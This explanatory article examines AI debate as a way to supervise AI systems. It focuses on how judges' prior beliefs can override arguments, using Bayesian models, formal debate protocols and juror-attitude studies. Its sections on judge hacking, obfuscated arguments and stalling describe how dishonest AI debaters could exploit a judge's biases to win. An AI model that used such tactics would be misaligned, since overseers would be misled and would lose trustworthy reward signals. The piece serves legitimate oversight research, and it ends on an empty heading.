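# Judges' prior beliefs and the outcome of AI debates

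## How an AI debate is judged and what it means for a prior to override the arguments

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. Whoever runs the debate either accepts the winning answer or uses the verdict as a reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) at OpenAI proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*.

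Debate is one of several proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided, a task researchers call *scalable oversight*. Developers train language models partly on human judgements. People say which outputs they prefer, and training pushes the model towards that kind. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, the model merely learns to sound truthful.

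Debate could help because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater then replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports and only has to assess the final point.

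Debate also depends on the judge being open to the arguments. A person who already believes the lie may hear the refutation and dismiss it. Irving and colleagues raised this worry and called it belief bias. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists "idiosyncratic priors" first among the ways that people introduce systematic error into training. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

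### The debate, round by round

In the original game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but the debaters may give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues hoped that training would push both towards honesty.

Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, because testing whether the truth wins requires somebody to argue for a falsehood. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters answer a question about a science fiction story that they can read but the judge cannot. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. They may quote the story,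 and a software tool marks which quotations are genuine. The judge then chooses an answer. Khan and colleagues had their AI judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, because the order swayed those judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the three simultaneous rounds, cut each turn to 100 words and removed the hidden text. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters never learned what the judge believed beforehand.

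Michael and colleagues gave the judge a more active role. Their judge first states a probability for each answer, then revises the probabilities at every turn and may question the debaters between rounds. The judge also decides when to stop, with a small score penalty for each extra round. The debaters see the probabilities, so they know which answer the judge favors as they write.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge faces one AI instead of two. The consultant argues for an assigned answer, and the judge asks questions for a few rounds before choosing an answer. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training AI on people's preferences. In both, a person deals with a single system that may be misleading them. The consultant defends the wrong answer exactly half the time, so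 a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%.

That even split is artificial, since real systems are right more often than not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested "open" consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used something close to it with a model that answered 75% of the questions correctly, and told participants that the model was right most of the time. Deferring to the model is then a decent strategy, and it rests on a belief the judge holds before reading the arguments.

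### From verdict to reward

The judges in these experiments have been university debaters, paid online participants and AI models weaker than the debaters. Paying people to judge every debate in large-scale training would be too expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a separate model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. That model would also learn any leaning the human judges share.

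In a training run at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one copy of a model write solutions to mathematics problems and another copy criticise them. The judge was a weaker model that stayed unchanged throughout. It voted eight times on each exchange, and if six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Taking eight votes evens out the judge's randomness but does not correct a bias that affects every vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also treat debate as a way to label rewards, with a judge who sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's case.

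After training, nobody has to hold the debate. The system can simply answer, and its answers carry whatever the judges rewarded.

### Priors and general leanings

A prior is the probability a judge gives an answer before hearing any argument on it. A general leaning is a standing attitude, such as trust in prosecutors or distrust of health agencies, that shapes priors on many questions. A judge's leaning is sometimes a poor stand-in for their prior on a specific question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people with sceptical ones, then asked both about specific claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. This is true, but someone who believes in masks could easily reject it. Despite their sharply different leanings, the two groups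 were about equally accurate before the debates. The mainstream judges got 64.2% of the claims right and the sceptical judges 62.0%.

Carro and colleagues wrote their questions to tie a judge's general beliefs more closely to the specific claims being debated. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept a falsehood about 1970s American policy on them, because the general belief implies it. They call a judge with the true general belief *grounded* and a judge with the false one *erroneous*.

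A judge can also have a prior about the debaters. Recchia and colleagues observe that people hired to evaluate a system may assume it is extremely competent, because someone is paying for the evaluation, and carry that assumption over to the question being tested.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the belief a judge ought to hold after hearing evidence. It is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

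The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing these arguments if one answer is true, divided by the probability of hearing them if the other is true. When experimenters assign the sides, the fact that someone defends an answer is not evidence for it, since someone would defend it either way. The evidence comes from how well the case holds up, such as a genuine quotation or an objection the opponent never answers. A point the judge had already taken into account adds no further evidence.

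A judge who is 80% sure of the false answer gives it odds of 4 to 1. If the arguments favour the true answer by 3 to 1, the odds on the false answer fall to 4 to 3, or 57%, and the judge still gives the wrong verdict. For a judge who starts at 60%, the same arguments move the odds from 3 to 2 to 1 to 2, and the judge switches to the true answer. Arguments of this strength produce the correct verdict only when the prior on the false answer is below 75%. A judge who is 95% sure of the false answer would need arguments that favour the true one by more than 19 to 1.

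How much losing the verdict matters to the honest debater depends on how debaters are rewarded. If only the winner is rewarded, the honest debater gains nothing by lowering the first judge's confidence in the wrong answer from 80% to 57%. Michael and colleagues instead scored each debater by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. Under that rule, the same shift raises the honest debater's score from −2.32 to −1.22, so a good argument helps even when the judge still favors the wrong answer.

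### Three judges who look alike

An override is a verdict that follows the judge's prior even though the arguments, fairly weighed, support the other answer. The judge who started out 80% confident in the false answer gave such a verdict, since the arguments favoured the truth by 3 to 1. That judge reasoned correctly, but the prior odds of 4 to 1 for the false answer outweighed the arguments.

Other judges reach the same verdict differently. One way to describe them is to take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, and put a weight *w* on the arguments:

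log(odds after) = log(odds before) + *w* × log(likelihood ratio)

A Bayesian judge gives the arguments a weight of 1. A judge who discounts unwelcome arguments gives a weight below 1 to those against the favoured answer. A judge with an unusual standard of proof may give the arguments a weight of 1 and still refuse to change the verdict until the new answer is, say, 75% certain. All four judges in this table heard the same 3-to-1 case for the truth.

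| Judge | Belief in false answer, before | Weight on arguments | Belief in false answer, after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior, honest updating | 80% | 1 | 57% | False answer |
| Moderate prior, honest updating | 60% | 1 | 33% | True answer |
| Moderate prior, unwelcome arguments discounted | 60% | 1/3 | 51% | False answer |
| Moderate prior, 75% certainty required to change | 60% | 1 | 33% | False answer |

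Demanding odds of 3 to 1 against an answer before giving it up has the same effect on the verdict as tripling the prior odds on that answer, so it is impossible to tell the two apart from verdicts alone.

Only the discounting is clearly a fault. If the first judge is right four times in five when reporting 80% certainty, then after a 3-to-1 case for the other side the original answer is still right four times in seven, and abandoning it would make the judge less accurate. A correct prior can also protect a judge from a skilful liar. A judge who starts 80% sure of the true answer and hears a misleading debate worth 3 to 1 for the false one ends 57% sure of the true answer and still chooses it. Yang (2026) argues in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* that using a prior is not in itself a defect in AI systems that analyse data, and that an analyst with one may reach a better answer.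 Yang adds that people often delegate a task to find out what a particular body of evidence shows, and a conclusion that relies on beliefs they never supplied can mislead them. This objection also applies to debate, and is fairly strong there, because people most want debate on questions where judges' own priors deserve the least trust.

A demanding standard of proof can be sensible too. If wrongly approving a drug does more harm than wrongly delaying it, the judge should require more than "more likely than not" before approving it. Such a standard becomes a problem when a judge applies it, without saying so, to a task that only involves picking the more likely answer. Clearer instructions might prevent this.

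Discounting has no comparable defence, because the weight a judge gives the evidence depends on which answer the judge would like to be true. It is hard to prove, though, because reasonable suspicion can look like bias from outside, as in Yang's example of a judge who is confident that American elections are sound and so is more suspicious of a report of fraud in one. A weight below 1 can also come from *conservatism*, psychologists' term for a general under-use of evidence, which can apply to welcome and unwelcome evidence alike. People also misweigh the prior itself. In the experiments in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, most participants gave the prior too little weight and many also under-used new evidence, but the two habits appeared to be unrelated in individual participants.

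*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) models motivated reasoning as an extra term in the log odds, as if the person had received one more signal in favour of the attractive answer. It tests for this bias in a setting where a Bayesian would not change their trust in a source. Participants first name a figure they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that it is too high or that it is too low, from a source that either always tells the truth or always lies, and judge which kind of source sent it. Because they consider both possibilities equally likely, the message should not affect their trust in the source. But they rated messages that suited their political party 9 percentage points more likely to be from the truthful source. Debate does not allow such a clean test, because its arguments do carry information.

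### Measuring an override

Researchers have to record the prior before the debate begins. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating, showed the debate, and asked again. Khan and colleagues instead gave the questions to separate "naive" judges who saw no arguments. This gives an average starting point for the group but can't show which judges changed their views. Michael and colleagues recorded individual priors, and their choice of fictional stories kept those priors between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. This suited their aim of isolating the effect of the arguments, but their results provide very little evidence about override because almost no judges had a prior strong enough to override the arguments.

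The form of the question also matters, because Bayes' rule needs probabilities, and a confidence rating of 60 on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" is not a 60% probability. Changes in belief are best compared in odds, because percentage points can make a confident judge seem to have ignored the debate. If the arguments favor the other side 3 to 1, a judge who follows Bayes' rule moves 27 percentage points from a starting belief of 60%, 23 from 80% and only 9 from 95%.

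The mix of judges also affects measured accuracy. If 90 out of 100 judges start out right and no judge changes their answer, accuracy after the debate is 90%, and the method looks effective even though it had no effect. Carro and colleagues therefore made roughly half their judges grounded (starting with the right answer) and half erroneous (starting with a wrong one). With an even split, judges who never change their answers score 50%.

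Final accuracy doesn't show how many judges changed their answers, so it helps to count changes in both directions. A harmful reversal goes from right to wrong, and a beneficial reversal goes from wrong to right. If 50 of 100 judges are right at the start, fifteen beneficial and five harmful reversals bring accuracy to 60%. Thirty beneficial and twenty harmful reversals give the same accuracy, but two in five of the judges who started out right end up wrong. The rate of harmful reversals also depends on the denominator. Among the mainstream judges of Rahman and colleagues, harmful reversals occurred in 8.6% of debate sessions, which is about 13% of the sessions where the judge started out right.

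Even a full count of reversals compares verdicts with the truth, whereas override is defined in terms of the arguments. A judge who stays wrong after hearing a poor case for the truth has not overridden anything, and in 46% of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The best available remedy is to show the same transcript to judges who start on opposite sides and have them state probabilities before and after reading it. If they all weigh the arguments alike, their odds will shift by the same factor in the same direction. If each side shifts less when the transcript goes against it, discounting becomes the more likely explanation, though reasonable suspicion of the debaters could produce the same pattern. A judge whose stated probability crosses 50% but whose verdict doesn't change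 is applying a different standard of proof.

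## What formal models of debate assume about the judge

Most mathematical work on debate treats the judge as a fixed procedure for answering small questions and derives how much two strong debaters can establish with it. This leaves out the judge who hears a good argument and remains unconvinced. Irving and colleagues set the pattern with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

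"AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that it stays fast as questions get longer. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that such an algorithm can solve (the class P). If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the pair can handle problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find (NP). An opponent who attacks the solution extends the range again, and so does each further reply. Once the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

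Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes lie below some very large number. Alice states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob points again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, and test whether that last number is prime.

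This is the best theoretical reason to hope that debate can bypass a judge's prior. The judge may have a strong hunch about the total, but the rules require a decision on only one number, about which the judge probably has no hunch.

The guarantee depends on the judge. The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is some fast judge with whom debate gives the right answer. The designer picks that judge, who makes no mistakes at the last step, so a lie always leaves a false step for the opponent to find. Real judges, however, have prior beliefs. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as only analogies, and they treat the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical one that could fail in a given setting.

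Belief bias is one way debate could fail. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply might rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, Bob may have no chance to establish that premise. Irving and colleagues thought there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but they did not know whether people are above it.

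They suggested several remedies in case people are not:

- take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges
- give more weight to better judges, whom researchers could identify through separate tests or by agreement with a stronger signal, such as the majority verdict
- change the instructions or the setting, for example by asking people what is known and not what they believe
- find out which questions people judge badly, and avoid relying on debate for those
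- train the judges, or let them improve with practice

Taking a majority vote among judges, or giving more weight to judges who agree with the majority, works poorly when most judges share a mistaken prior. The vote returns the shared mistake, and the weighting favors the judges who make it. Separate tests of judges look more promising, since Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias. They also expected skilled debaters to influence judges' bias themselves, which would help only if reducing that bias is easier than amplifying it.

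### A judge with the right prior

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) gave the judge an explicit prior. Their model, feature debate, represents the world as a long list of features, some of which determine the answer to a question. Each argument reveals the value of one feature. Debaters gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge hears N arguments from each side and then forms an expectation of the answer. A debater scores well if the answer they named is closer to that expectation than the opponent's.

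Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge knows the true probabilities of different worlds and updates correctly on each argument. The judge's only weaknesses are limited patience and a failure to account for the debaters' selection of evidence, which it takes at face value.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, the true answer wins because either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge's prior then hardly matters. One extra feature can be enough to change this. For example, a claim may be true only if ten independent conditions hold, in a debate where each side has nine turns. The honest debater proves nine of the conditions while the opponent talks about irrelevant facts, so the judge has to rely on the prior for the tenth. A judge who gives it even odds ends up 50% sure of the claim, while one who believes that such conditions hold one time in ten ends up 10% sure and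 rejects the claim even though it is true.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more arguments than the other. They also describe a stalling tactic in which a dishonest debater keeps raising objections that sound serious and take several turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a surface impression. Here too, the judge relies on prior beliefs to decide what the debate left unresolved.

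In a second version of the model, arguments are independent pieces of evidence that make an answer more or less likely without proving it. The judge adds them to the prior in log odds, as Bayes' rule requires. With a correct prior, the only error comes from evidence that the debaters had no time to present. Kovařík and Carey left biased judges to future work, but the effect of a biased prior follows from their model. A judge who starts at 4 to 1 on an answer that deserves even odds will have odds four times too high at every later point. Extra rounds do not remove that error, though it matters less if the evidence keeps favouring one side. Kovařík and Carey constructed their examples of debate failing as worst cases, and they warn that such behaviour might become the norm with a biased judge.

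One proposed check is to reverse the speaking order and distrust the debate if this changes the debaters' rewards much. This works well for detecting a judge who sides with whoever spoke last. It would miss a biased prior, because the order makes no difference when the evidence is independent, and the same bias is present both times.

### When competition makes the prior irrelevant

Long before AI debate, economists studied advocates trying to persuade a decision-maker, and they found that under some conditions the decision-maker's starting beliefs don't affect the decision. The standard reference is Milgrom and Roberts's 1980s paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which examines the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can withhold facts, but whatever they present is verifiable.

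As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the key condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A debate between opposing answers seems to meet this condition, because the debater with the true answer always gains from proving it. The judge's prior then has no influence, because a proof of the true answer could not exist if the other answer were true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore infinite, and it outweighs any prior short of complete certainty.

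That reasoning requires not only rival debaters but also that one of them has the proof, has time to present it, and faces a judge who recognises it as proof. In most AI debates, the debaters offer evidence weaker than proof. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, software marks genuine quotations, so the judge can verify the quotations but not the inference from a quotation to an answer. A strong prior can still outweigh an inference that is only probable.

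Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally sufficient to bring out the truth when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, and that it may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed. Sophistication here includes knowing how to interpret silence. A buyer who knows that the seller has a test result and would show a good one can treat a missing result as bad news, and so may learn the truth from one seller without a competitor. A judge who trusts the favoured side too much would lose this protection, because the judge would not treat that side's silence as bad news.

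Silence is also important in Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), which compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if nobody proves anything.

In an invented example, party A would have proof nine times in ten if A were right, and party B would have proof three times in ten if B were right. Neither produces any, which happens 10% of the time when A is right and 70% of the time when B is right, so the silence favours B by 7 to 1. An arbitrator with no prior leaning should rule for B, but one who began at 9 to 1 for A still rules for A, at odds of 9 to 7. The ruling therefore depends on the prior, and Shin's result does not cover cases where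 the prior is unfounded, because the arbitrator in Shin's comparison is impartial.

Other models are less favourable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an idealised investigator. Their adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, their investigator averages a sample, and neither method is always better. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, drop the assumption that evidence is verifiable. In their model, an arbiter can decide on priors alone or hear parties who can misrepresent the evidence at a cost. This is closer to AI debate, where a debater can say something false and hope the judge believes it. When statements can be false, they are no longer proofs, so a judge who reasons well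 has to rely partly on the prior.

### Allowing for a judge who is wrong

Later theory of AI debate shifted to what the debaters can compute. One worry was obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case whose flaw the opponent cannot find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offered a protocol that avoids the problem for some questions, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on it.

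In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob either contests one of them or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the claim is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of them do and the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one wrongly counted paper would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find that paper. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

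That is a sensible restriction when people's judgements are fuzzy. AISI lists this kind of stability among the properties that researchers may be unable to prove and should test on human subjects. But the guarantee still assumes that the human's answer at the final step is correct. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theory treats human judgement as a black-box oracle, which the protocol can query but not inspect. They prove that as long as human judgement is treated this way, no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on this class of problems.

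Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, kept the oracle but allowed it to be wrong. Irving starts from an ideal procedure that would break a question into a huge tree of smaller ones and ask a human every question at the ends of the branches. The tree is too large for this to be practical, so debate follows only the branches that the debaters dispute. Asking a question again averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones, so where people are systematically wrong, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions. In a separate comment, Irving noted that systematic bias can break the ideal procedure before the debate rules come into play.

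The 2025 proposal assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to overrule the human. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate until they reach a question for the human.
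3. If the question is outside Bob's set, the human's answer stands.
4. If it is inside the set, Bob replaces the answer with any other.

With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. An argument that needs three particular answers to favor Alice will fail, because Bob can overrule any of them. An argument that needs most of 30 answers to favor her will succeed if all 30 do, because at least 20 will remain after Bob's changes. Since this argument survives any changes Bob could make, it also survives correcting all the human's real mistakes.

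Alice can lose while defending a true claim if its support is fragile, because Bob may overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones.

In practice, Bob's set could also be far too large to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, the debaters ask Cliff whether to overrule the human, and they reset Cliff each time to keep the answers consistent. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff overrules too often. However, Cliff would have to plan a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to build up the plan during the debate.

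### Which questions count towards ε

The distribution μ could mean the questions people ordinarily face or the questions that trained debaters end up asking them. Irving points out that these may be extremely different. Debaters could steer towards strange questions that rarely come up in ordinary life but account for most of the human's mistakes. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then give little assurance about the debate.

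A shared prior is the hard case because its errors are concentrated on one topic. Suppose ten of the 1,000 questions concern a particular vaccine, and every available judge holds the same false belief and gets all ten wrong. The error rate is 1%, but because the mistakes all concern the vaccine, Alice can argue for a falsehood about it and the judge will agree with her at every step. She would struggle to build a false case from ten scattered mistakes. Spreading the argument over many sub-claims does not help, because the same false belief determines the judge's answer to each one.

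If the designers measure ε against ordinary questions, Bob can overrule all ten answers and block the false claim. But he can also block a true claim about the vaccine, so the protocol avoids the error only because it can't establish anything that depends on those answers. If they measure ε against the questions that come up in debates, the assumption may fail. If debaters steer 600 of every 1,000 questions to the vaccine, the human is wrong 60% of the time, and an ε of 1% lets Bob correct one mistake in sixty. Raising ε to 60% would let him overrule most of the human's answers, so he could block almost any argument.

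Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, reached the first of these problems through an analogy. In it, the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about whether one particular program does. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give, so Bob can rewrite every one of them. Wei Dai asked whether Bob really gets to choose which answers to rewrite after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the question comes first.

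Wei Dai also objected that nobody can verify ε by experiment, because many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the human's. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Where larger teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, researchers can compare ordinary judges with them and get "some purchase on ε", provided they know μ, which is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing".

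Neither option deals well with a shared prior. Experts may hold the same false belief as ordinary judges, and the first option, which compares the two groups, would then count their mistake as agreement. The comparison is still worth doing, since it would expose false beliefs that ordinary judges have and experts do not. The second option sets ε by how much caution the developer can tolerate, which has no particular connection to how often judges are wrong.

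Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and many of these mistakes are close to random, but manipulation produces mistakes in a direction the manipulator can predict.

### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. Debates that narrow to one sub-claim are especially vulnerable to it. If a true claim rests on 1,000 true sub-claims and the judge would assess 999 of them correctly, a dishonest Bob needs only to steer the debate to the remaining one. A dishonest Alice can arrange her case so that its false step is one the judge believes. Narrowing kept the judge's hunch out of the prime-counting debate, but here it leads to the sub-claim where the judge's prior does the most damage.

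Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They say it also argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk, and calls urgently for solutions. Kenton and colleagues, who have trained debaters, expect judge hacking to be the default outcome with current models and protocols unless designers restrict the players.

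In a small experiment in the original debate paper, debate concentrated the judge's errors on a few digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network judge to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one of them always honest, each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Its mistakes on random pixels had been fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on eights and nines. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy.

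Irving and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the rules, which let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. If they were right, changing the rules would fix much of the problem. A human judge's prior is harder to fix this way, because the honest debater may already be free to show the decisive evidence and the judge may still not accept it. A jury would help if some of its members accepted the evidence, which depends on how much people's leanings differ and how strongly those leanings influence their verdicts.

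## How well jurors' attitudes predict verdicts in mock and real trials

Jurors, much like debate judges, hear two opposing advocates and decide between them. Researchers have studied what sways jurors since the 1950s. To test how well general attitudes predict votes, they usually ask people for their views on crime and punishment, show them a trial, and compare their answers with their verdicts. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated, about two-thirds of which used mock juries. Most debate judges decide alone, so their verdicts are most comparable to those that individual jurors favour before deliberating.

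### One attitude, in verdicts per hundred jurors

One much-studied leaning is authoritarianism, a readiness to obey authority and to punish people who defy it. The Jury Expert's *Take Me to Your Leader* (2009) lists studies in which authoritarian jurors convicted more often, thought the defendant more likely to be guilty and chose harsher punishments. It also quotes a 1993 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Narby and colleagues, who thought that measures of *legal* authoritarianism, the same outlook applied to courts and defendants, might help to identify biased jurors. Devine and colleagues likewise count authoritarianism among the traits with a consistent effect on juries. Ellsworth's *Some Steps Between Attitudes and Verdicts* (2003), however, lists it with the stereotypes that are not very useful for predicting verdicts. These views are compatible, since an effect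 can be consistent across studies and still be too small to help much in predicting any one juror's verdict.

Ellsworth counts more than a dozen studies over thirty years on how attitudes to the death penalty relate to verdicts, including surveys, interviews with real jurors and mock trials. In every one, jurors who opposed the death penalty were less likely to convict. The attitude typically explains about 4% of the variance in verdicts, a correlation of about 0.2.

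In a close case, 50 of 100 jurors might vote to convict. If half of the 100 support the death penalty, a correlation of 0.2 between attitude and vote means that about 30 of the 50 supporters convict and about 20 of the 50 opponents do. Someone who guessed each vote from the juror's attitude would be right 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. If the case is stronger and 80 of the 100 convict, the same correlation means that 44 supporters and 36 opponents convict. Knowing a juror's attitude then doesn't improve the guesses, because "convict" is the best guess for both groups.

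That is a poor way to identify a biased individual, but the effect accumulates over many verdicts. If the attitude causes the difference, a pool of only supporters would convict 60 times in 100 in the close case, and a pool of only opponents 40 times. A developer who trained debaters on thousands of verdicts from one such pool would be rewarding them partly according to the pool's attitude.

The direction of a juror's bias can also change with the type of case. Ellsworth cites some evidence that supporters of the death penalty, who convict more readily for serious crimes, are more inclined than opponents to acquit in drunk-driving cases. Researchers once looked for people who would convict in any kind of case and mostly did not find them. They now expect a juror's attitudes to affect verdicts in some types of case and not in others.

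Attitudes closer to the disputed issue tend to predict verdicts better. *What's in the Box?* reports an experiment with Canadian mock jurors in an insanity case, in which 50 chose "guilty" and 32 chose "not criminally responsible". Only their attitudes to the insanity defence were related to that choice. Their views on the purpose of punishment were related only to a finer measure that combined the verdict with their confidence in it.

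Two studies of rape cases found that jurors' acceptance of rape myths (false beliefs that tend to excuse the attacker or blame the victim) predicted their verdicts. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, 156 mock jurors judged a real contested case, and those who accepted more rape myths were less likely to convict. Gender also made a difference, but ethnicity and education did not. A statistical model that combined attitudes, personality and demographic facts classified 64% of individual verdicts correctly, while always guessing the more common verdict would have been right at least 50% of the time. In *Intimate partner rape*, which concerns a case against a former partner, ethnicity and education also predicted verdicts. For debate, this suggests asking judges about the subject of the question rather than relying on their politics or background.

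### Questionnaires built to predict verdicts

The most developed instrument is the Pretrial Juror Attitude Questionnaire. Curley, Murray and colleagues, in *Verdictspotting*, describe its 29 statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They form six subscales:

- conviction proneness, a general readiness to convict
- system confidence, or trust that the justice system works
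- cynicism towards the defence
- racial bias
- social injustice, which concerns unequal treatment by the courts
- innate criminality, the belief that some people are criminals by nature

Curley and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Lecci and Myers in which the questionnaire accounted for 21% of the variance in mock jurors' verdicts before deliberation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46, or guessing roughly 73 of 100 verdicts correctly when verdicts are evenly split. System confidence and conviction proneness accounted for most of the questionnaire's predictive power. After deliberation, the questionnaire accounted for 15.1% of the variance, but this result is hard to interpret because members of a jury influence one another's verdicts.

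The questionnaire also accounted for 7.6% of the variance in whether jurors changed their verdicts during deliberation. Surprisingly, jurors with stronger leanings in either direction were more likely to switch. Perhaps they were more often in the minority and gave in to the others.

Curley and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their own experiment. They played two short audio summaries of murder trials to 128 people, most of them students. Each extra point on the questionnaire raised the odds of a guilty verdict by about 5%. Scores ran from 54 to 101, with a standard deviation of about 10. By their model, a juror one standard deviation below the average would convict about 15% of the time, and a juror one standard deviation above it about 34% of the time. That gap is large for two fairly ordinary people, but questionnaire scores still leave most of the variation in verdicts unexplained.

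Farrell and Givelber (2010) point out in *Liberation Reconsidered* that mock jurors know their verdicts won't send anyone to prison. Mock jurors may therefore think less carefully and rely more on their attitudes, or they may find it easier to follow the evidence. This is a serious problem for predicting real juries from mock trials, but it matters less for experimental debates, because the paid participants who judge them are in much the same position as mock jurors.

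A correlation between jurors' attitudes and their verdicts does not show whether the attitudes reflect a prior belief about guilt or a standard of proof. An older questionnaire, the Juror Bias Scale, was designed to measure the two separately. Its "probability of commission" items concern how likely a juror thinks it is that accused people committed the crime, and its "reasonable doubt" items concern how much certainty the juror demands. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* gives an example from the first group, a statement that defence lawyers care about money and not about guilt or innocence. Someone who agrees with it may have no strong prior about defendants but discount their lawyers' arguments. So the items meant to measure the prior seem partly to measure how much weight a juror gives one side's arguments.

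### Ellsworth's paradox

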